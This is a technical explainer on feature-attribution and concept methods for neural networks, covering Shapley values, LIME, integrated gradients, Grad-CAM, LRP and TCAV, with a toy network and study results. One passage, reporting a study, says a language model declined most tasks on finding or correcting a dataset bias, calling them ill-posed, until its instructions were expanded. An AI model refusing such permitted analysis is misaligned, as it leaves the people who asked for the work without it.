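LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. A different approach starts with the properties that a fair set of scores should have. Lloyd Shapley worked out such a system in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions and the winnings are the network's output. With M regions, the Shapley value of region i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

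The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible. Equivalently, we can reveal the regions one at a time and average how much the output rises when region i appears, over every possible order. In the toy network, x1 adds 4 if x2 is already visible, which happens in half of the 24 orders, and 0 otherwise, so its value is 2. The four values are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and they add up to 5, the difference between the output for the full image and the output for an empty one.

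Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores and a baseline add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature absent from the original input scores zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

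Calculating the values directly for M regions takes 2^M network outputs, or more than two million for 21 regions. Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, estimates them from a sample of masks. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but with different weights and no penalty. A mask with k visible regions gets a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of masks with k visible regions. The weight is infinite for the full image and the empty one, so in practice KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the network exactly on both.

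| Regions hidden (of 4) | Number of masks | LIME weight, ν = 0.25 | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | exact match required |
| 1 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003 | exact match required |

LIME concentrates on images close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives an image with one region left as much weight as an image with one region missing. Fitted to all sixteen masks, KernelSHAP returns the Shapley values, with an intercept of 0:

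surrogate = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1·x3 + 0·x4

This surrogate differs from the unweighted fit only in its intercept. It is exactly right on the eight masks where x1 and x2 are both visible or both hidden, including the full image, and wrong by 2 on the other eight. Its R² over all sixteen masks is therefore only 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the unweighted fit. Since both fits give the regions identical scores, R² is a poor guide to which scores to believe.

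The scores agree here because the toy network combines regions only in pairs. If an output of 1 required three regions together, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3, but LIME with a wide kernel would give each a coefficient of 1/4.

The uniqueness result does not specify what it means for a region to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP's results depend on how it fills in hidden features, and that by default it treats features as independent. This assumption rarely holds for neighbouring parts of a photograph.

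### A surrogate that borrows the network's last layer

Explain Any Concept, Sun and colleagues' method that takes its regions from SAM, also scores them with Shapley values. It estimates these values from 50,000 random combinations of regions, which took more than 24 hours for one image when run on the target network. The method therefore trains a small surrogate for each image and calculates the Shapley values from that.

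The target network is a ResNet-50. Most of its layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer turns those features into scores for the labels. The surrogate replaces all but the last layer with a small module, h, which takes a list of ones and zeros recording which regions are visible and learns to produce features that the last layer can use. Sun and colleagues freeze the last layer and train h until the surrogate's outputs match the target's on a sample of masked images. The surrogate works only for the photograph it was fitted to, but it takes little compute to run.

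The surrogate was compared with a linear one and with a version that had to learn its own last layer. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Surrogate | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's last layer, frozen | 81.8 | 87.1 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 203–252 |
| Own last layer | 50.4 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 222–289 |
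| Linear | 78.1 | 74.9 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 31–131 |

The surrogate improved when it used the last layer of the network it was meant to explain, and this made much more difference than replacing the linear model with a more flexible one. Without that layer, the flexible surrogate did far worse than the linear one, probably because it had to learn how features relate to labels from masked versions of a single photograph.

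The linear surrogate still came close on three of the four measures and took less time. The experiment also didn't compare the surrogate's Shapley values with the target's, which would be the most direct test. Sun and colleagues had no target values because they judged them impractical to calculate, but that was partly because they asked for 50,000 samples. In *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to reach good accuracy on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 columns. If images with a few dozen regions behave similarly, it would be practical to check a handful of them directly.

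### Masked images are unlike the training data

Every method so far depends on the network's outputs for images with regions removed. The network was not trained on such images, so its outputs may reflect how unusual the image is as well as the loss of the region.

The colour used to fill hidden regions can change an image classifier's label. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent, and hid all but one of its eleven regions. When they filled each hidden region with its average colour, the label was still "Eskimo dog", at 77 per cent. When they filled the hidden regions with black, the label changed to "Siberian husky", at 59 per cent.

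Both colours have drawbacks. Filling each region with its average colour often leaves the edges between regions visible, and these can reveal what the image shows. It also barely changes a region that was nearly uniform, such as a clear sky, so LIME can score that region near zero even if the network relies on it. Black removes more but adds sharp new edges around whatever remains.

One remedy is to make the altered images more natural. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, blurred regions, added noise to them or changed their contrast instead of painting over them. They also replaced the distance in LIME's weights, which only counts hidden regions, with a measure of how different two images look to a person. With this measure, the explanations of a clean photograph and a distorted copy were more alike.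 Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, had found the same with 70 ImageNet photographs and their distorted copies, using only pairs with the same top two labels. The average difference between a pair's explanations was 1,181 with LIME's usual distance, and 739 and 756 with two perceptual distances.

These results concern stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. The measure of difference is also an unscaled sum of squares, so shrinking all the coefficients would look like an improvement. A lightly blurred region is still mostly visible, which makes it hard to tell what the network would do without it.

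Jethani and colleagues instead train a second model on images with parts missing, so missing regions no longer fall outside the training data. Its target is the original network's output for the complete image, and it learns to estimate the network's average output given only what is visible. However, the scores now reflect the information a region carries, whether or not the network uses that region. If x3 and x4 always appeared together in real images, x4 would receive the same score as x3, although x4 is not connected to any neuron. Rudin's example of a surrogate that explained a risk score by race shows the same error.

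### Results vary with sampling and kernel width

LIME's weaknesses are well known because the method is so popular. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. The survey sorts the problems that the variants address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. These problems interact. For example, drawing more masks makes the results more stable but takes longer.

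Kernel width matters even when chance plays no part. Suppose again that we fit all sixteen masks of the toy network without a penalty:

| Kernel width | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME's default, 0.25 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Very narrow | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the full image and the four images with one region hidden affect the fit, so each coefficient is the drop in the network's output when that region alone is hidden. With a wide kernel, each coefficient is the average drop over all combinations of the other regions. Both are reasonable measures of importance, but a reader who sees only a coloured map can't tell which one it shows. The default setting gives a mixture of the two, and it assigns a small score to x4 although x4 has no effect on the output.

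The effect can be worse in more complicated models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that, for tabular data, a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, so a feature that counted in favour of a prediction counts against it. The paper recommends wide kernels, partly because the coefficients all go to zero when the width is very small. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the kernel should be narrow where the model is highly non-linear, but that a sensible width is "difficult, if not impossible" to specify when the model's shape is unknown, which is usually the case for anyone who needs an explainer.

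LIME's explanations also vary because it samples masks at random. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one photograph, with 16,384 masks each time. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, where 1 means identical. They attribute the low overlap to the masks' tiny weights. With 20 regions, a mask that hides half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so almost no masks affect the fit and the penalty dominates it.

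Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to tiny weights, but their explanation applies only to the version they use, which measures Euclidean distance. That distance grows with the number of hidden regions. LIME's default code uses cosine distance, and at the same kernel width it gives a mask that hides half the regions a weight of 0.50, however many regions there are. The default version can still be unstable when there are too few masks for the number of regions.

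Tan and colleagues' remedy is useful in either case. Their method draws masks that are close to the original and weights them equally, instead of drawing masks evenly and then discounting most of them. With a kernel width of σ = 1, each region stays visible with a probability of 0.73. The method converges on the same coefficients as LIME but needs far fewer masks.

### Must a surrogate be wrong?

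Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. More masks and a better kernel would not answer this objection. She suggests calling the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

The toy network supports her argument but also shows its limits. The unweighted surrogate is wrong on all sixteen masks, yet it correctly implies that x4 is irrelevant and that x3 adds 1. It would be a mistake, however, to conclude from it that x1 adds 2, because x1 never adds 2. Whether the surrogate's error matters therefore depends on what the reader concludes from it.

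The first step of the argument also fails for a surrogate that covers only one image. An image with eleven regions has 2,048 masked versions, and a large enough decision tree can reproduce the network's output for every one of them. Sokol and Flach chose trees as surrogates because trees can produce many kinds of explanation, and their method also guarantees a perfect match with the network under certain conditions. Such a tree couldn't replace the network, because it doesn't apply to any other photograph. Perfect agreement wouldn't make the tree faithful, just as it doesn't make the sixteen-row lookup table faithful, and a tree with 2,048 branches would be unreadable.

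Sullivan (2024) gives a more general reply from the philosophy of science in *SIDEs*, pointing out that scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, and do not count them as failures. On this view, the task is to separate idealisations from explanations that deceive. This matters in practice because a developer can build a model so that explainers of this kind give misleading explanations of it.

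*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a position between the two, holding that explanations produced after training can give a general grasp of a model but not an understanding of why it produces its outputs. Such explanations are close to what Rudin calls "summaries". Even *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that her objection has gained mathematical support from proofs that producing explanations that are both interpretable and exact is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

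Even a rough summary can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same images again with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The fault was also large and simple. The study supports using surrogates to search for errors, but not to certify that a model has none.

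### When a close match misses what makes the network accurate

Rudin's objection concerns the places where a surrogate and a network disagree. Eshbaugh examines how much their agreement is worth. His measure, the *linearity score*, is the R² between a network's outputs f(x) and those of the linear surrogate g(x) that imitates them best:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

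A linearity score λ near 1 means that a linear model can reproduce almost everything the network does. This λ is unrelated to the penalty in LIME. Eshbaugh first checked the measure on artificial data, the curve y = x·sin(x) with some noise. The network fit the data with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits.

The second dataset recorded medical insurance costs. The network's linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate closely imitated the network. But the surrogate predicted the actual costs poorly by comparison, with an R² of 0.67, against 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The 8 per cent of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included what made the network better than the linear model.

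But this doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate can do worse only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern, which the surrogate copies. The gap between the two linear models is 0.11 and the network's total error is 0.13, so a simple linear correction would have to be able to remove nearly all of the network's error. That would be odd for a well-trained network, so the size of the gap may be due more to this particular network, or to how the surrogate was fitted, than to surrogates in general.

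For the third dataset, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 per cent of incomes and also tested it on the poorest and richest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both the middle and richest groups. But the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 smaller in the richest. The network was less accurate on incomes it had not seen, and the linearity score did not reflect this.

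Eshbaugh's surrogates cover a whole dataset, while LIME's cover one image, so Eshbaugh's figures don't apply directly to LIME. They also don't undermine LIME's stated purpose, which is to describe the model rather than the world. But they do show that a common inference is unsupported. A close match between a simple surrogate and a network tells an auditor something about the network's outputs, but by itself gives no reason to think the surrogate's coefficients show why those outputs are accurate.

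## Tracing the score through the network's own weights

LIME estimates the importance of regions by running the network on about a thousand altered images. An analyst who has the weights can instead calculate how sensitive the output is to every pixel in a single pass, without a second model. The calculation is *backpropagation*, which training algorithms also use. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and combines the weights along every path to the input. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed 13 explanation methods on image classifiers. Most gradient methods took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image. LIME took 1.5 seconds, and sliding a patch across the image to hide one area at a time took 11 seconds.

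### Gradients and gradient times input

The *gradient* for an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. In a ReLU network, a path adds the product of its weights to the gradient if every neuron on it is active, and adds nothing otherwise. When all four regions of the toy network are present, both neurons are active. The path from x1 through h1 has weights of 1 and 4, so x1 has a gradient of 4, and so does x2. The gradient for x3 is 1, and the gradient for x4 is 0 because it has no path to the output.

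These numbers correctly predict the effect of small changes. For example, reducing x1 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.4. They are less reliable for large changes. Hiding x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 4, not the predicted 8. The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

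The analyst also has to decide whether to keep the gradient's sign. Many heat maps show only its size, so a reader cannot tell evidence for a label from evidence against it, as Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) point out in a review of medical imaging.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the input's value, much as one multiplies a coefficient by a value in a linear model. In the toy network every input is 1, so the scores are still 4, 4, 1, 0. They add up to 9, but the output is 5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of these scores plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. The bias of h1 is −1 and the output changes by 4 per unit of that bias, so the missing term is −4. In practical networks, they found that normalisation layers, which rescale activations,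 often act as biases much larger than the explicit ones, so the sum of the scores can be far from the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *integrated gradients* to avoid the problem of flat regions. The analyst picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

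IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network, the baseline is the image with every region absent. At a point α of the way along the line, all four inputs equal α, so h1 is active only when 2α − 1 is above zero, in the second half of the line. The gradient for x1 is 0 in the first half and 4 in the second, an average of 2. The scores are 2, 2, 1 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. They add up to 5, the change in output from the baseline. The method's scores always add up to this change, a property called *completeness*, which is the same as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.

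In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. With five evenly spaced steps, three fall in the second half of the line, so x1 and x2 each get 2.4 and the total is 5.8. With 20 steps, the scores are exact. If the total doesn't match the change in output, the sum probably needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300.

A bad baseline is harder to detect. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends one with an output near zero, but an image containing only x1 also gives the toy network an output of zero. From that baseline the scores are 0, 4, 1, 0, and x1 seems irrelevant because it doesn't change between the baseline and the input. A black baseline likewise gives every black pixel a score of 0, so the map could not show that a classifier recognised a black cat by its fur.

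The match with the Shapley values is also partly luck. If h1 were ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 2), the network's output for each of the sixteen combinations of present and absent regions would stay the same, so LIME's scores and the Shapley values would not change. But integrated gradients would score x1 at 2.67 and x2 at 1.33, because the line passes through half-faded images on which the two networks differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and Shapley values also disagree for a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, and they call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

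They show that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal scores to features with equal roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that several other sets of axioms also single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

### Grad-CAM

Single pixels are rarely meaningful, so Grad-CAM stops the trace before it reaches them. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a *feature map* that records how strongly a pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the maps Aₖ from the last convolutional layer:

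wₖ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Suppose two maps cover a 2 × 2 grid. The first has activations of 3 and 1 in the top row and a weight of 0.5. The second has an activation of 2 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −1. All other activations are 0. The weighted sum is 1.5 and 0.5 in the top row, and 0 and −2 in the bottom row. The final ReLU turns −2 into 0, so a position that counted against the label looks the same as one that made no difference.

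The main choice is which layer to use. Late layers hold more recognisable patterns but have a coarse grid. A 7 × 7 grid on an image 224 pixels wide gives cells of 32 × 32 pixels. In some networks, the final features don't work. The standard vision transformer, ViT, cuts an image into patches but bases its label on one extra "class token". The final patch features therefore receive no gradient, and Nishankar and colleagues had to use an earlier point in the last block.

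### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the output as an amount of credit and passes it back one layer at a time. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, set out the basic rule, LRP-0:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the credit of neuron j, aᵢ is the activation that neuron i sends it, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j before its ReLU. In the toy network, the output has a credit of 5 and passes 4 to h1 and 1 to h2. For h1, z is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so x1 and x2 each get 4 from it. These credits equal gradient times input, as they always do in ReLU networks.

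Other rules limit the influence of negative terms or small denominators. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so x1 and x2 share the 4 points of h1 equally. The γ rule increases each positive weight by γ times its value, which gives results between those of LRP-0 and z⁺. The ε rule reduces noise by adding a small constant to the denominator, which also removes some of the credit.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
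|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, all regions absent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, only x1 present | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 6.33 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Analysts often use different rules in different layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the usual recipe for images, with the γ rule near the input and either γ or ε nearer the output. It criticizes the need to adjust the constants, or mix the rules, for each dataset. Without known correct scores, it is hard to tell whether a setting is better or just produces a tidier picture.

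Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, the toy network could have two copies of x1 and compute h1 as ReLU(2·first copy − second copy + x2 − 1). No output would change, and LRP-0 would still give 4 to each input, but the z⁺ rule would ignore the negative connection and give 2.67 to x1 and 1.33 to x2.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. Integrated gradients is one method that passes the test. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also pass. Such methods describe only the function from inputs to outputs, so they can't be faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stronger sense, which concerns the values inside the network.

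### The scores do not reveal the conjunction

None of the rows in the table shows that x1 and x2 count only together. A network that computed 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 would get the same integrated gradients, 2, 2, 1, 0, although its inputs don't interact. Using the weights to calculate one number per input discards the information that distinguishes the two networks. The bias term of −4 hints that some quantity has to exceed a threshold, but it doesn't show which quantity.

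The same arithmetic works for internal neurons. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) expresses gradient times input for an internal component as its change in activation between two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. Between the empty image and the full one, h1 scores 4 and h2 scores 1, which add up to 5. These scores correctly identify h1 as the more important neuron, but they don't show what it detects. To find that out, someone has to read its incoming weights of 1 and 1 and its bias of −1, which mean that it fires only when x1 and x2 are both present. This is much harder in a large network, because a neuron's inputs usually come from other neurons that also need explaining.

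### Comparisons on transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks. Transformers instead combine information through *attention*, which lets each image patch or word draw on the others. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a method that works on one type of network also works on another. They applied 13 methods to eight classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In their *pointing game*, a method succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel falls in a box around the object. A randomly chosen pixel falls in the box about 61 per cent of the time.

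| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| LRP for attention (AttnLRP) | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The average correlation between the methods' rankings on different networks was only 0.35. Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position use information from the whole image. EfficientViT's final features vary less across the image than Swin's, and Grad-CAM's highest score is often outside the object. AttnLRP has special rules for the multiplications and normalisation inside attention, but its published version had none for the other types of transformer in the study.

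LIME was steadier than the weight-based methods, scoring between 0.80 and 0.94 on all eight networks. This is weak evidence that LIME is better. Its superpixels are large, so its peak may land in the box more easily. On a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score that falls on the object itself, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 on Swin-B, compared with 1.00 on the first measure, but the researchers didn't calculate this share for LIME. Both measures test overlap with the object, not faithfulness. Of the study's two measures of faithfulness, one could not separate the methods and the other was inconclusive.

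LRP rules for transformers are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions miss the credit due to positional encodings, the numbers that represent the position of each patch or word. In its examples, maps made from that credit alone were about as good as AttnLRP's and covered more of the object.

For text, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. On an overall faithfulness score based on masking words, integrated gradients got 14.6 and gradient times input got 8.7 for factual recall. The scores were 61.6 and 29.2 for reading comprehension, and 11.1 and 1.7 for film reviews. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can score well on some tests of this kind just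 because more of the text is left unmasked.

Long answers raise another problem, because a language model's later words depend on both the prompt and its earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces credit back to the prompt through the intermediate words instead of directly. This improved all five attribution methods tested, by an average of 11 per cent on two question-answering datasets and 16 per cent on mathematics.

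### Impossibility results

Some failures occur even when the analyst chooses the settings well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule based on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to changes in a feature near the input.

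An input's attribution score doesn't always show how a small change in that input would affect the output. Suppose two credit models take income as their only input, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant whose income is 1. Model A's output equals income. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at an income of 1. Both outputs are 1 higher for the applicant than at the baseline, so every complete method, whose scores must sum to that difference, gives income a score of 1. But a small rise in the applicant's income would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

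The theorem covers both integrated gradients, which needs the network's weights, and KernelSHAP, which needs only queries. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. The plain gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes correctly, because it measures their effect. The theorem also doesn't cover Shapley values for regions that are either present or absent, because it requires features with more than a few possible values.

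Because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how the methods perform on networks people train in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature or to tell if the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests covered single pixels, and the version of LIME added random noise instead of hiding regions, so the results are weak evidence about LIME with superpixels.

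Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too sharply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 per cent of the cases in which the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

Arora and colleagues follow similar advice for the internal components of language models. Their method uses gradient descent to rank the components so that the top-ranked ones preserve the model's behaviour when the rest take their values from a different input. A single training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on it. The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It should have some advantage there, because it trains on almost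 the same quantity that the benchmark measures.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a different limit. A map with one score per input can't be both complete and constant within each region where the network behaves as a single linear function. The gradient is constant within each region but isn't complete. Because integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, their scores must sometimes change within a region. In one example, the output is 3·x1 + x2 at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), but integrated gradients rank x2 first at one point and x1 first at the other. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the limit by also scoring the biases, which gives scores of 4, 4, 1, 0 and −4 for the toy network.

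Correlated features are another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can reflect each model, stay the same when the model is retrained and put every feature in order. The proof, which has been checked by computer, covers overall importance rankings of any kind, including those from SHAP and from gradients. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. An explanation of one network can still be correct, since two trained networks may rely on different features, but it is risky to draw conclusions about the world from it.

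*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scoring each feature separately fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can solve the problem. Merging x1 and x2 solved it for the toy network, but an analyst first has to know which features belong together.

### Giving the weights to a language model

Someone who can't read a network's weights might ask a language model to do it. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested this on small networks that predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. Liu and Yang trained the networks on simulated patients, so they knew the right answers. For some networks, they planted a relationship in the data between the risk of death and made-up laboratory values. It was either a threshold, above which one value raised the risk, or an interaction, where the risk rose only if two values were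 both high. The data for the other networks had no planted relationship.

The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to explain each network and write a simple surrogate for it. Liu and Yang compared three conditions: the weights in the prompt with no tools, a calculator loaded with the weights, and a calculator that could only run the network and return its predictions. A script scored each surrogate, counting a relationship as recovered if the surrogate got the direction right and gave the relationship at least half the strength it had in the network. For networks with no planted relationships, the script counted false alarms.

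| Network size | Weights in prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 weights | 12 of 12 recovered | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 weights | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 weights | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Across all network sizes, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs with a calculator and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Without a calculator, results on the larger networks varied widely between repeats. When Astra failed, it had worked out the gradient at one typical patient and used it to describe the whole network. The gradient was correct for that patient but could not show how the network behaved for other patients.

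Being able to run the network therefore made a large difference, but also having the weights made no difference that Liu and Yang could measure. The same was true when Astra looked for a group of patients whose deaths the training data under-recorded. It found the group in all six runs with a calculator, including three without the weights. A simple search script that used only predictions found the group in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote the script.

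The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra declined tasks. With a one-sentence system instruction and no calculator, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or correcting this bias, usually giving the reason that the task had no unique answer. It declined none of 24 when given a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue.

Weights may still be useful for explanation despite these results. The scoring covered only the networks' behaviour, which can be learned from predictions, and not which neurons produced it. The networks also had at most 20 inputs. Backpropagation computes a gradient in one pass, while estimating it from predictions takes about one extra run per input. That is easy for 20 inputs, but a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 150,000 runs.

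Correcting the bias was the hardest task and the only one that required editing the weights. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the affected group's risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale and leave everyone else's unchanged. With a calculator, Astra raised the group's risk by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' risk by an average of 0.2. A simple script that turned one neuron into a detector for the group did slightly better. This kind of correction depends on knowing what individual neurons do. For example, someone who wants to change how the toy network responds to x1 and x2 together without affecting x3 has to know that h1 is the neuron to edit.

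## Extracting concepts from an image classifier's activations

In the toy network, h1 alone detects x1 and x2 together, so its weights show what it stands for. Large image classifiers rarely have one neuron for each thing a person would name. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, used two existing tools to match the neurons of a ResNet-50 to words and found that one word could match several neurons, and that the best match varied between images. Most concept methods therefore work with directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

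### Fitting a direction to labelled examples

The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It has five steps:

1. The analyst collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. The analyst runs the network on both sets and records the activations in one layer.
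3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to a length of 1.
4. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", the sensitivity is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, multiplied by v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

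The hidden layer of the toy network has two activations, h1 and h2, and the gradient of the output with respect to them is (4, 1). Suppose the concept is "x3 is present". If the examples differ from the random images only in x3, the direction is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. But if every example also shows x1 and x2, and the random images show none of the three, the direction represents everything the examples have in common. It is then (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity is about 3.5.

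The TCAV score is 1 in both cases because it depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, not their sizes. In any layer followed only by a linear step, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single concept vector can score only 0 or 1.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept if its average score doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and, reflecting a gender stereotype, "female" for aprons.

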